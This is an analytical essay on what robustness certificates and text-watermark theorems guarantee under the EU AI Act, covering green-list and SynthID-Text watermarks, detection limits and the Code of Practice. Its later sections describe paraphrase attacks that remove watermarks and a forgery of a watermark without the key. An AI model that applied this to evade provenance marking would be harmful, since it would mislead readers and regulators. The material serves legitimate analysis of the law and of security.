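Researchers who certify classifiers use "robustness" to mean resistance to small changes in the input, usually ones made by an attacker. Lawyers don't all use the word this way. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act's robustness requirement as concerning unintentional causes and place adversarial examples under cybersecurity. On that reading, a robustness certificate is mainly evidence of cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate attempts to get round a system's safeguards, and treats accidental failures separately. The label matters little to a provider, because Article 15 of the Act requires protection against both attacks and accidental failures.

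More importantly, the Act regulates systems, whereas a certificate is about a model. *Regulating AI Agents* stresses that Article 15 is about how a deployed system behaves when somebody interferes with it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the article as covering drift (changes over time in the data a system receives), attacks, component failures and safe recovery. Its suggested checks include stress tests, monitoring for drift, and deliberately breaking parts of the system to see whether the rest keeps working.

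The table compares Article 15 with a certificate that covers all changes to an input within a fixed distance.

| Article 15 | Distance-bounded certificate |
|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy | Certified accuracy on labelled test pictures, if the developer reports it |
| Errors, faults and inconsistencies | Accidental changes to the input within the radius, such as faint noise |
| Problems from interaction with people or other systems | Not covered, unless they amount to a small change in the input |
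| Feedback loops | Not covered, and each retrained model needs a new certificate |
| Data poisoning and tampered components | Not covered, because the proof starts from the finished model |
| Adversarial examples | All those within the radius and none beyond it |
| Attacks on confidentiality | Not covered |
| Detecting and responding to attacks | Not covered |
| Consistent performance throughout the system's life | A stable answer for certified inputs, as long as the model stays the same |

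### Unreasonable risk

The moral demand is that nobody should expose people to unreasonable risk, and it would still exist if the EU repealed the Act. Whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and who would suffer it. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) includes a principle of "no harm", which requires people to look for risks to individuals, communities and the environment and deal with them in advance. It also includes a warning that ethical questions rarely have a yes-or-no answer that holds in every context.

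*Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance, even though the robot and any proof about it are the same. The harm also depends on scale, since one bad driver does less damage than a fleet of cars that all make the same bad decision.

The distribution of harm can make a risk unreasonable even when the total is low. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10 of 100 people with tuberculosis. The first misses a few people at every clinic. The second misses 10 of the 12 at a rural clinic with an old X-ray machine, and nobody elsewhere. Patients at the rural clinic could fairly object to the second classifier. Consent also matters, since a patient who is told about the risk can refuse the scan, but a pedestrian has no say in which detector an approaching car uses.

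Article 9 comes close to this demand by requiring that the remaining risk be "acceptable". *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects that word with proportionality and with the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company should keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit. A certificate can show that one possible cause of harm is absent, but different evidence is needed to work out what else the company could have done and at what cost.

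### A certified chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells a classifier that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.0. Each image has 224 by 224 pixels, with grey values from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by one of 255 grey levels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 224/255, or about 0.88, which is within the certified radius. Brightening every pixel by five levels moves it about 4.4, well outside the radius. A different exposure setting on the X-ray machine could plausibly brighten an image that much.

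Tamponi and colleagues would ask what has to stay stable, and under which changes. They compare two published studies that used similar neural networks to detect disease. In one, researchers looked for kidney cancer in tissue images and tested the network against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, researchers looked for signs of tuberculosis in X-rays. They trained the network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American ones to see whether it still worked for a different population. A distance-bounded certificate would address the kind of attack tested in the kidney study, but not the change of population in the tuberculosis study.

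A classifier can have high certified accuracy and still be useless. If 100 of 10,000 people screened have tuberculosis, a program that labels every picture "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 99% at any radius but misses all 100 patients.

Before anyone may call the company's classifier safe for use in a hospital, at least the following must also be true:

1. The hospital runs the certified classifier, using the arithmetic that the proof assumes.
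2. The labels on the test pictures are right. If doctors wrote them after looking at the same pictures, the classifier may have learned the doctors' mistakes.
3. The classifier finds enough of the people who are ill, and somebody has justified what counts as enough.
4. The hospital's patients and machines resemble those in the tests, and someone will notice if they change. *Science of Safe AI* warns that any new patient may differ from those in the training data.
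5. Attackers cannot do something worse than alter a picture slightly, such as swapping two patients' files.
6. The system fails safely if it receives a blurred picture, a child's X-ray or no picture at all.
7. Doctors do not trust its answers more than its accuracy justifies.
8. Its mistakes do not return as training data. A patient whom it wrongly calls healthy may never have a laboratory test, so the hospital's records would list that patient as healthy too.
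9. Missed cases do not fall mainly on one group of patients.
10. The remaining risk is acceptable compared with the alternatives, which might be an overworked radiologist or no screening.

The company can test some of these before sale, but several depend on the hospital, and the last is a judgement about values as well as facts.

Certification can also make patients less safe, because certified classifiers are often less accurate. Suppose an ordinary classifier finds 95 of the 100 patients and a certified one finds 90. If attackers alter one X-ray in every 10,000, the hospital would miss five more patients to prevent at most one successful attack. If attacks were common, the certified classifier could be the better choice. To choose between them, the hospital needs an estimate of how often attacks happen, and no certificate includes one.

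### Assurance cases

Safety engineers organise lists like this one in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, for example that the classifier is safe enough for tuberculosis screening at a certain hospital. The engineers divide this into smaller claims and support each with evidence. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer them or admit that they remain open.

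The company's certificate would support the claim that slightly altering a picture does not change the classifier's answer. A trial at the hospital might support the claim that the classifier works on the hospital's machines. A reviewer could then object that an attacker might swap two patients' files, and the company would have to point to its access controls, because the theorem does not cover swapped files.

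Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, sketch two assurance cases for language models. In the first, a model translates code from one programming language to another. Tests check that the translation does the same thing as the original, and a separate program searches it for common security flaws. One recorded defeater, or reason the argument might fail, is that an attacker could use complicated edge cases that these safeguards miss. The second case concerns ordinary text, where Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect harmful output to be harder to detect. They assume that some attacks will succeed, so developers must keep revising the argument as new attacks appear.

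An assurance case lets reviewers see where the proof stops and what else the company is relying on, but it does not make the argument valid. Someone still has to judge whether the smaller claims together establish the main one. The company that wants approval usually writes the case, so it has a reason to overlook anything that would undermine the argument.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme would put much more of this argument into the mathematics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems with three components:

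- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a proof, open to checking, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For an insulin pump, the world model might describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, with a range of possible responses for each. The specification might be that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in any week stays below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the pump's controller keeps the risk below that limit. Such a proof would be much closer to what a patient wants than a proof that the controller's output is stable. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the specification is close to the requirement, and the world model makes many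 of the world assumptions explicit.

Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that nobody has the model or the detailed measurements needed for a strong guarantee about something as complicated as a human body. The specification is difficult too. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, such as "harm", because they usually have no formula. It also says that verification still scales badly to large systems.

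Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model, but argue that the model need not be exact. It can allow for uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and the guarantee can be a limit on a probability. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler, safer controller if the two diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs, which people or simpler programs could then check.

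These replies work well for the insulin pump, which has one job and a sensor that measures the quantity in the specification. They are less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because a monitor can't easily tell whether the assistant's advice has harmed someone. *Science of Safe AI* points out that monitors are limited because the right answer is often unknown while a system is running. Better provers would not solve this problem, because they can only work with the model and specification they are given.

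In 2026 the idea is easiest to apply where people can agree on a narrow specification. In the contracts that Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi describe, for example, a travel agent only has to prove that a hotel has the agreed rating, not that the family will enjoy it. A comparable guarantee about how a general-purpose system affects people in the open world is still a research goal.

### The assumptions behind 321 guarantees

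The survey of robots, vehicles and similar systems by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much a world model has to cover. The 423 assumptions they collected supported 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| The mathematical model, including whether it fits the machine | 53.8% |
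| External conditions, such as other vehicles, people and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical behaviour, timing and starting conditions | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Only 4% concerned recovery from faults, which Article 15 also requires. Security accounted for 1%, partly because the survey did not focus on it.

Li and colleagues expected safety guarantees to depend heavily on perception, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can't avoid one. Yet assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees. Many safety guarantees also held only if the machine started in certain states. For example, a proof that a car will never hit the one in front might require it to start at least 30 metres behind, and a buyer who overlooked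 this condition would expect too much of the car.

The survey can't show how often these assumptions fail in practice. Li and colleagues note that researchers may omit some assumptions from their papers for lack of space, and that the survey's selection of papers probably favours mathematical modelling over perception.

They want researchers to state two probabilities with each probabilistic guarantee: how likely the machine is to behave as promised, and how likely it is that the data behind the guarantee was good enough to support that figure. They also want precise, testable assumptions about sensors. One paper in the survey already has such an assumption. Its safety proof holds only if no more than a set number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. An operator can check this by counting missing measurements while the machine is running.

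## What do the theorems about watermarks guarantee?

EU law now requires companies to mark what their AI systems generate so that software can detect it. An image file can carry a signed label, but a label attached to text is lost when somebody copies and pastes it. Developers therefore hide a statistical signal, called a watermark, in the choice of words. Researchers have proved several useful properties of watermarks, but terms like "undetectable" and "robust" have narrower meanings in these theorems than in ordinary speech.

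### Favoured words and a secret key

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses many such choices to leave a pattern that someone with a secret key can detect.

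Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this:

1. Combine the previous token with the secret key, and use the result to start a random number generator.
2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. Anyone with the key can recreate the same lists later.
3. Raise the model's scores for the green tokens, then let it pick a token as usual.

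At the strength tested, each green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to each red one. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the chance of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. But predictable text carries very little of the watermark. If the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of following "Barack", "Obama" stays more than 99% likely even when it is red.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens written without the key should contain about T/2 green ones. For a text with G green tokens, the detector calculates

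z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds T/2. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z is above 4, which takes 129 green tokens. Text written without the key gets that far about 3 times in 100,000. Their watermarked texts of this length had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector found 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, often because the model was repeating something it had memorised.

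### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green list changes the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method, keeps them and uses the key only to choose among tokens that the model has already drawn. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament:

1. Combine the key with the previous four tokens to get a random seed.
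2. Use the seed to give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. Draw candidates from the model's usual probabilities, for example eight candidates for three rounds. The same token can appear more than once.
4. Pair the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss breaks ties. The last token left becomes the next token of the text.

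The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text should average higher because tokens that score 1 tend to win.

Google tested whether users would notice the watermark by sending a random share of its Gemini chatbot's queries to a watermarked model and a similar number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, and neither was statistically significant. The test measured quality, so it provides no evidence about how well the watermark survives editing. Gemini has used SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

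In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested detection with the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. They set the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. It found 39% of watermarked 200-token prose passages and, depending on the model, 56% or 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code it did little better than guessing. Their detector used a simple average of the scores, and Google's trained detector might do better. Outsiders can't run the same comparison on Gemini or Claude, because neither Google nor Anthropic has released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

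### A limit on false positives

For many watermarks, researchers can prove that the detector has at most a probability α, chosen by the operator, of flagging a text written without the key. The proof makes no assumptions about how people write, because the randomness comes from the key. Programs that look for an "AI style" can't offer this guarantee, because their errors depend on whose writing they examine.

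The proof assumes that the text is independent of the key and that the lists or scores behave as if they were truly random. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes the second assumption as a standard idealisation. Repetition can also invalidate the calculation. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist who writes "Barack Obama" thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

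The theorem's probability is also an average over possible keys, but a company has to pick one. If a student's essay, written without AI, happens to score highly under that key, testing it again will give the same wrong answer.

A 1% limit on the false-positive rate still allows up to 10,000 false flags, on average, in a million human texts. If a detector at this limit also receives 10,000 watermarked texts and finds 39% of them, it correctly flags 3,900 texts and wrongly flags 10,000, so 72% of its flags are wrong. Requiring z to be above 4 would reduce the false flags to about 30, but the detector would also miss more watermarked texts.

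The theorem does not limit how many watermarked texts the detector misses. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a missing mark does not mean a person wrote the text, which might be too short, have been heavily edited or come from a model without a watermark. Even a correct detection can't show whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited it for a student.

### An unchanged output distribution

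Dathathri and colleagues prove that a tournament between pairs does not change how likely the model is to choose each token. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 70% and "grey" 30%, and the tournament has one round. Both candidates are "overcast" 49% of the time, both are "grey" 9% of the time, and they differ 42% of the time. Averaged over all keys, each token wins half of the pairs that differ. "Overcast" therefore wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

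With a single key, however, the same four preceding tokens always produce the same scores, so the same next token tends to be chosen whenever they recur. Dathathri and colleagues therefore distinguish guarantees for one token, for a whole response and for several responses together. Their main version has the guarantee for a whole response because it switches off the watermark when a sequence of four tokens recurs within that response. Separate answers to the same question still become somewhat more alike. A guarantee across many responses would reduce this effect, but it would make the watermark harder to detect and take more computation.

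The theorem is about an average over keys, so it does not rule out a difference under a particular key. In the tests by Nemecek and colleagues, one model's programs passed their checks 60.7% of the time with the watermark and 63.8% without it. The other model showed no measurable loss. For prose, adding the watermark changed measured quality no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did.

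An unchanged distribution is also no evidence that anyone can detect the watermark, because a model with no watermark has the same property.

### Undetectable without the key

An "undetectable" watermark can still be useful to a regulator who wants to detect AI-generated text, because the keyholder can find the mark. A watermark is called undetectable if, without the key, no program with a realistic running time can tell the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This holds even if the program queries the model repeatedly and chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

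Undetectability is a stronger guarantee than an unchanged distribution for one response. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) notes that every undetectable watermark leaves the distribution unchanged, and proves that its framework can produce an undetectable watermark. Like much of cryptography, the proof assumes that a certain mathematical problem, here one about noisy equations, is too hard for computers to solve. The key must also stay secret.

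Popular watermarks often lack this property. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) introduces statistical tests that recognise three common families, including green lists, using only queries to the model. SynthID-Text's guarantee for a single response does not make it undetectable either, because someone who collects many responses might notice that they vary less than expected.

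### Robustness to a stated set of edits

Some watermarks provably survive a limited number of edits. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate this with a strict version of their method, in which the model never picks a red token. Suppose somebody changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, because the new token may be red and it also determines the list for the token after it. At least 600 tokens remain green, so z is still at least 6.3 and the detector finds the watermark.

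The argument holds even if the editor knows the key and chooses every change to do the most damage. It resembles a robustness certificate in this, and it has the same weakness, because a paraphrase can change most of a text's tokens without changing its meaning.

### Replacing a tenth of the words

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how much of a watermark survives more ordinary editing, as part of a proposal for auditing watermarks. They make four assumptions:

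- The editor replaces each token with the same probability, independently of the others.
- The editor does not know the key.
- The length of the text, and its division into tokens, stay the same.
- A score becomes random if the editor replaces any of the tokens it depends on.

Consider a tournament with one round and a model that always has two equally likely tokens to choose from. The chance that both candidates are the same token, called the collision probability, is 0.5. If they are the same, the winner's score averages 0.5. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates have a 0, so its score averages 0.75. Watermarked text therefore averages

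0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625.

For a text with n scores and a false-positive limit of α, Delbianco and colleagues' test requires an average above

1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

With 200 scores and a limit of 1%, the threshold is about 0.607. An average of 0.625 is just above it, so chance variation makes the test miss about 30% of unedited watermarked texts.

Now suppose the editor replaces 10% of the tokens. Each score depends on five tokens, the current one and the four before it, and the chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The watermark had raised the average by 0.125, and only 59% of that increase remains:

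0.5 + 0.59 × 0.125 ≈ 0.574.

This is below the threshold, so the test now misses about five texts in six. The formula gives a cautious threshold, but a more exact threshold of about 0.58 would still miss roughly 60% of the edited texts. For longer texts with 2,000 scores, the threshold falls to about 0.534, and the test finds nearly all of the edited texts.

A company could easily overestimate how much editing its watermark can withstand if it counts only the scores that survive. If 118 of 200 scores survive, the other 82 still dilute the average, because the detector can't distinguish them from the survivors. In a simulation with 4,000 scores, Delbianco and colleagues found that counting only the survivors suggested a watermark could withstand replacing 36% of tokens, when the true limit was 20%.

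Deployed systems use more rounds than this example. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, which gives more evidence per token, although each later round adds less. But the next token in real text is often more predictable than a choice between two equally likely tokens. The example therefore doesn't show how well Google's or Anthropic's detector performs, though it does suggest caution about texts of around 200 tokens, the length above which the EU's voluntary code calls for a watermark.

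### No watermark survives every attacker

A guarantee against every attacker, rather than a stated set of edits, would be much more valuable. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. They prove that no strong watermark exists under four conditions:

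1. The watermark has a low false-positive rate. For any fixed text, the detector is unlikely to flag it under a randomly chosen key.
2. The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good a response to the prompt as the original.
3. The attacker can make random changes, without using the key, that have at least some fixed chance of preserving quality.
4. These changes can lead from any good answer to any other without getting stuck in a regular cycle. After enough of them, the result barely depends on the text the attacker started with.

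The proof uses the watermark's false-positive guarantee to show that an attacker can evade detection. After enough changes, the attacker's text is nearly independent of the key, like text written by someone who has never used the model. If the detector rarely flags text by such people, it will rarely flag the attacker's text.

In the simpler version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − α)/2, which is 45% when the false-positive rate α is 10%. This version requires the fourth condition to hold only for answers of roughly median quality or better, which is why the probability is halved. Extending the condition to lower-quality answers brings the probability close to 1 − α.

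Zhang and colleagues also removed three published watermarks from text generated by a Llama 2 model. On average, the detection scores fell below the threshold for flagging a text, even when that threshold was low enough to wrongly flag 5% of unwatermarked texts. GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. Two image watermarks failed in a similar test.

Watermarks can still be useful despite the theorem. Removing one takes some effort, and many people will copy a chatbot's answer without trying to hide its source. The theorem also doesn't specify how many changes the attacker needs, and some kinds of content could require a very large number. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning, either. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker may end up with a different essay that deserves the same grade, which would suit a cheating student but not somebody who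 wants to spread a particular false story. The theorem is consistent with the proofs about limited edits, because those proofs restrict what the attacker can do.

The conditions may be unrealistic in some cases. The third, for example, fails when a question has only one good answer, because any change then makes the answer worse, although watermarking also depends on there being more than one good answer. Zhang and colleagues expected the second condition to become easier to meet as models improved, since a model that can write good answers can usually recognise them too.

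### When human and machine text look alike

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit that does not involve an attacker. Give a detector one human text and one machine text, both chosen at random. Its AUROC is the probability that it gives the machine text the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Let d be the total variation distance between human and machine writing, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text. For every possible detector,

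AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

If d, the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine text, is 0.2, even the best detector can't achieve an area under the ROC curve above 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will get harder as models learn to write more like people. Their evidence comes from artificial text and from GPT-2, whose larger versions were closer to human writing by a simplified measure. Nobody can measure d directly for ordinary text, because there are too many possible texts.

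The bound is a serious problem for programs that look for an AI style, but much less of one for watermarks. A watermark deliberately makes a model's text different from human text, so d can be close to 1, and the bound then allows nearly perfect detection, as Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge. Editing and paraphrasing can lower d again.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that a detector can tell two sources apart, however small the difference between them, if it has enough independent samples. The same is true of the scores in the one-round tournament. A single score is 1 with probability 0.5 in ordinary text and 0.625 in watermarked text, so d is only 0.125 and the AUROC can't exceed about 0.62. The average of 200 independent scores has an AUROC above 0.99. But a teacher who has only one short paragraph can't collect more evidence from it.

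### Removal and forgery

Experiments confirm that paraphrasing can remove watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues used other language models to repeatedly paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate for a green-list watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. In one set of human ratings, 89% of the paraphrases scored well for grammar or text quality, but only 70% scored well for preserving the content.

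An attacker may instead want to put a company's watermark on text that its model never wrote. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) describes removal and forgery as opposite risks. Removal lets a plagiarist pass off a model's work as their own, while forgery could make a company appear responsible for hateful or false text. Sadasivan and colleagues forged a green-list watermark without the key. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, so it almost always scored the forged text higher than genuinely watermarked text.

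A watermark's robustness can help a forger. If the watermark survives small edits, a forger can insert "not" into a sentence the model wrote, and the detector will still link the model to a claim it never made. Protection against forgery therefore needs a separate proof, which *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) aims to provide.

The theorem about false positives assumes that the text is independent of the key, so a successful forgery does not contradict it. If a forger works out which tokens the key favours and alters someone's words to carry the mark, the altered text depends on the key, and the 1% limit no longer protects that person.

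## Does a watermark discharge the duty to mark AI-generated content?

Article 50 of the AI Act created the duty to mark AI-generated content. It requires that software be able to detect that AI generated or altered the content, but it does not mention watermarks. In some cases a company must also tell the people who see the content. A watermark can help with detection, but whether it satisfies the law depends on who can run the detector, how often the detector is right, and whether the company could feasibly have done better.

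### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Some of the duties fall on the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system, for example to make an advertisement. Somebody who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer. The first five paragraphs contain the main rules:

1. Providers of systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots, must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI.
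2. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated.
3. Deployers of systems that infer people's emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people concerned.
4. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
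5. This information must reach people clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Watermarks are relevant to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. They can't satisfy Article 50(4), because people must be able to see or hear a deepfake label without special tools, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *EU AI Act Update*. If a private person posts a deepfake as a joke, there may be no deployer who owes viewers a label, in which case the hidden watermark is the only signal that Article 50 provides for.

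Paragraph 2 exempts standard editing that does not substantially change what the user put in. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, translations and short outputs such as captions, according to Stephenson Harwood. Excluding translations may leave a gap. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which text watermarks did not survive translation. Somebody could therefore run a marked article through a translation program and get an unmarked one, apparently without either provider breaking the rule.

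### The Code, the guidelines and the end of the transition

Paragraph 2 adds that the provider's methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act does not define the four qualities, but a group of independent experts defined them in a voluntary code in June 2026 (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

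About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the Code by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member countries, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign must convince regulators that its own measures are good enough. But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. As Delbianco and colleagues point out, it does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

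The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets Article 50. They are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 but planned to adopt them formally only when every language version was ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted.

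The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is binding, gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking duty in paragraph 2. That transition is over, so the duty now applies to older systems as well as new ones. Providers do not have to mark content from before 2 August.

### Two layers and 200 tokens

For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, the Code requires at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Metadata can hold a detailed record, but social media platforms often strip it from uploaded files. A watermark usually carries less information but stays with the content. Providers may also keep logs or "fingerprints" of their output to compare with content they receive later, though this is not enough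 on its own.

Text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone. The provider must apply it to texts longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that the mark may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts. They therefore let providers restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, until better detectors are available. Under that restriction, an ordinary reader may have no way to check a text for the mark.

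Delbianco and colleagues stress that the duty to watermark begins at 200 tokens, and that a firm verdict may require more tokens, especially after editing.

The table compares the Code's four qualities with the theorems about watermarks.

| Quality | What the Code asks for | Closest theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can get a detection result and understand it | None |
| Reliable | Low error rates on content of different lengths, sizes and subjects | A limit on false positives, but not on missed texts |
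| Robust | The mark survives ordinary processing, including paraphrasing and repeated translation, and the provider tests it against plausible attacks | Survival of a limited number of edits |
| Interoperable | People can check content without trying every company's detector in turn | None |

The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, signatories test against their own, and regulators can review the results. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common method for interoperability. They could, for example, put a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or jointly run a detector.

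Two of the theorems match none of these qualities. The first proves that a watermark leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, which protects the person using the model, while Article 50 is meant to protect the people who see the output. The second proves that a watermark is undetectable without the key, so the company that holds the key controls who can check for it. In 2025, Souverain assessed the main families of text watermark against the four qualities and found that none satisfied all of them. Researchers had hardly studied interoperability.

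### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company and the system, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. As in Europe, the mark must be hard to remove only as far as is technically feasible. A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027.

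China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text too. They require hidden labels in a file's metadata and, in many cases, visible ones. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. This makes a hidden mark more useful to ordinary viewers, who don't have to suspect anything or find a detector. Article 50 doesn't require platforms to do this, and the EU's Code only encourages them to preserve the metadata.

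### What a detected mark establishes

Suppose a town official writes an accurate warning about contaminated tap water and asks Claude to improve the wording. A detector finds Claude's watermark in the result. In the next town, a hoaxer writes a false warning by hand, and the detector finds no watermark. Residents who relied on the watermark to identify deception would ignore the true warning and believe the false one.

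According to Delbianco and colleagues, a positive result supports only the narrow claim that the text carries the watermark of a particular provider's system. It does not show who submitted, edited or endorsed the text. Even the narrow claim can be wrong, because watermarks can be forged and detectors can return false positives. A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

One proposed detector has three possible answers: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". It compares a text's score with the scores of known watermarked and unwatermarked texts. If the score is plausible for both groups, or for neither, the answer is "inconclusive". The operator separately limits how often the detector wrongly attributes a text to the model and how often it wrongly rules out a watermarked one. A theorem guarantees both limits as long as new texts resemble the ones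 used for comparison. Heavy paraphrasing would break that assumption, but the method at least doesn't force a verdict on a borderline text.

None of these answers shows whether a text is true or whether anyone was deceived. According to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the rules are meant to help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". In Jackson and Zave's terms, that purpose is the requirement, and a detectable mark is the specification. The world assumptions are that the mark survives until the content reaches a viewer, and that the viewer is suspicious enough to check, has access to a detector, and understands its answer. The theorems about limited edits address only part of the first assumption.

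### What a valid signature leaves open

The best-known system for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that developed it. The Code names no particular technology, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says C2PA is the only one that fits the Code's description. In outline, it works like this:

1. An image generator writes a record of the picture's provenance, such as "AI created this picture" and the date.
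2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company.
4. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, recalculate the hash and see whether the two hashes agree.

Checking the signature does not require the secret key, unlike checking the usual text watermark, so the company can let anyone do it without making forgery easier. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the record and that the picture has not changed since, provided the key has stayed secret and the cryptography is sound.

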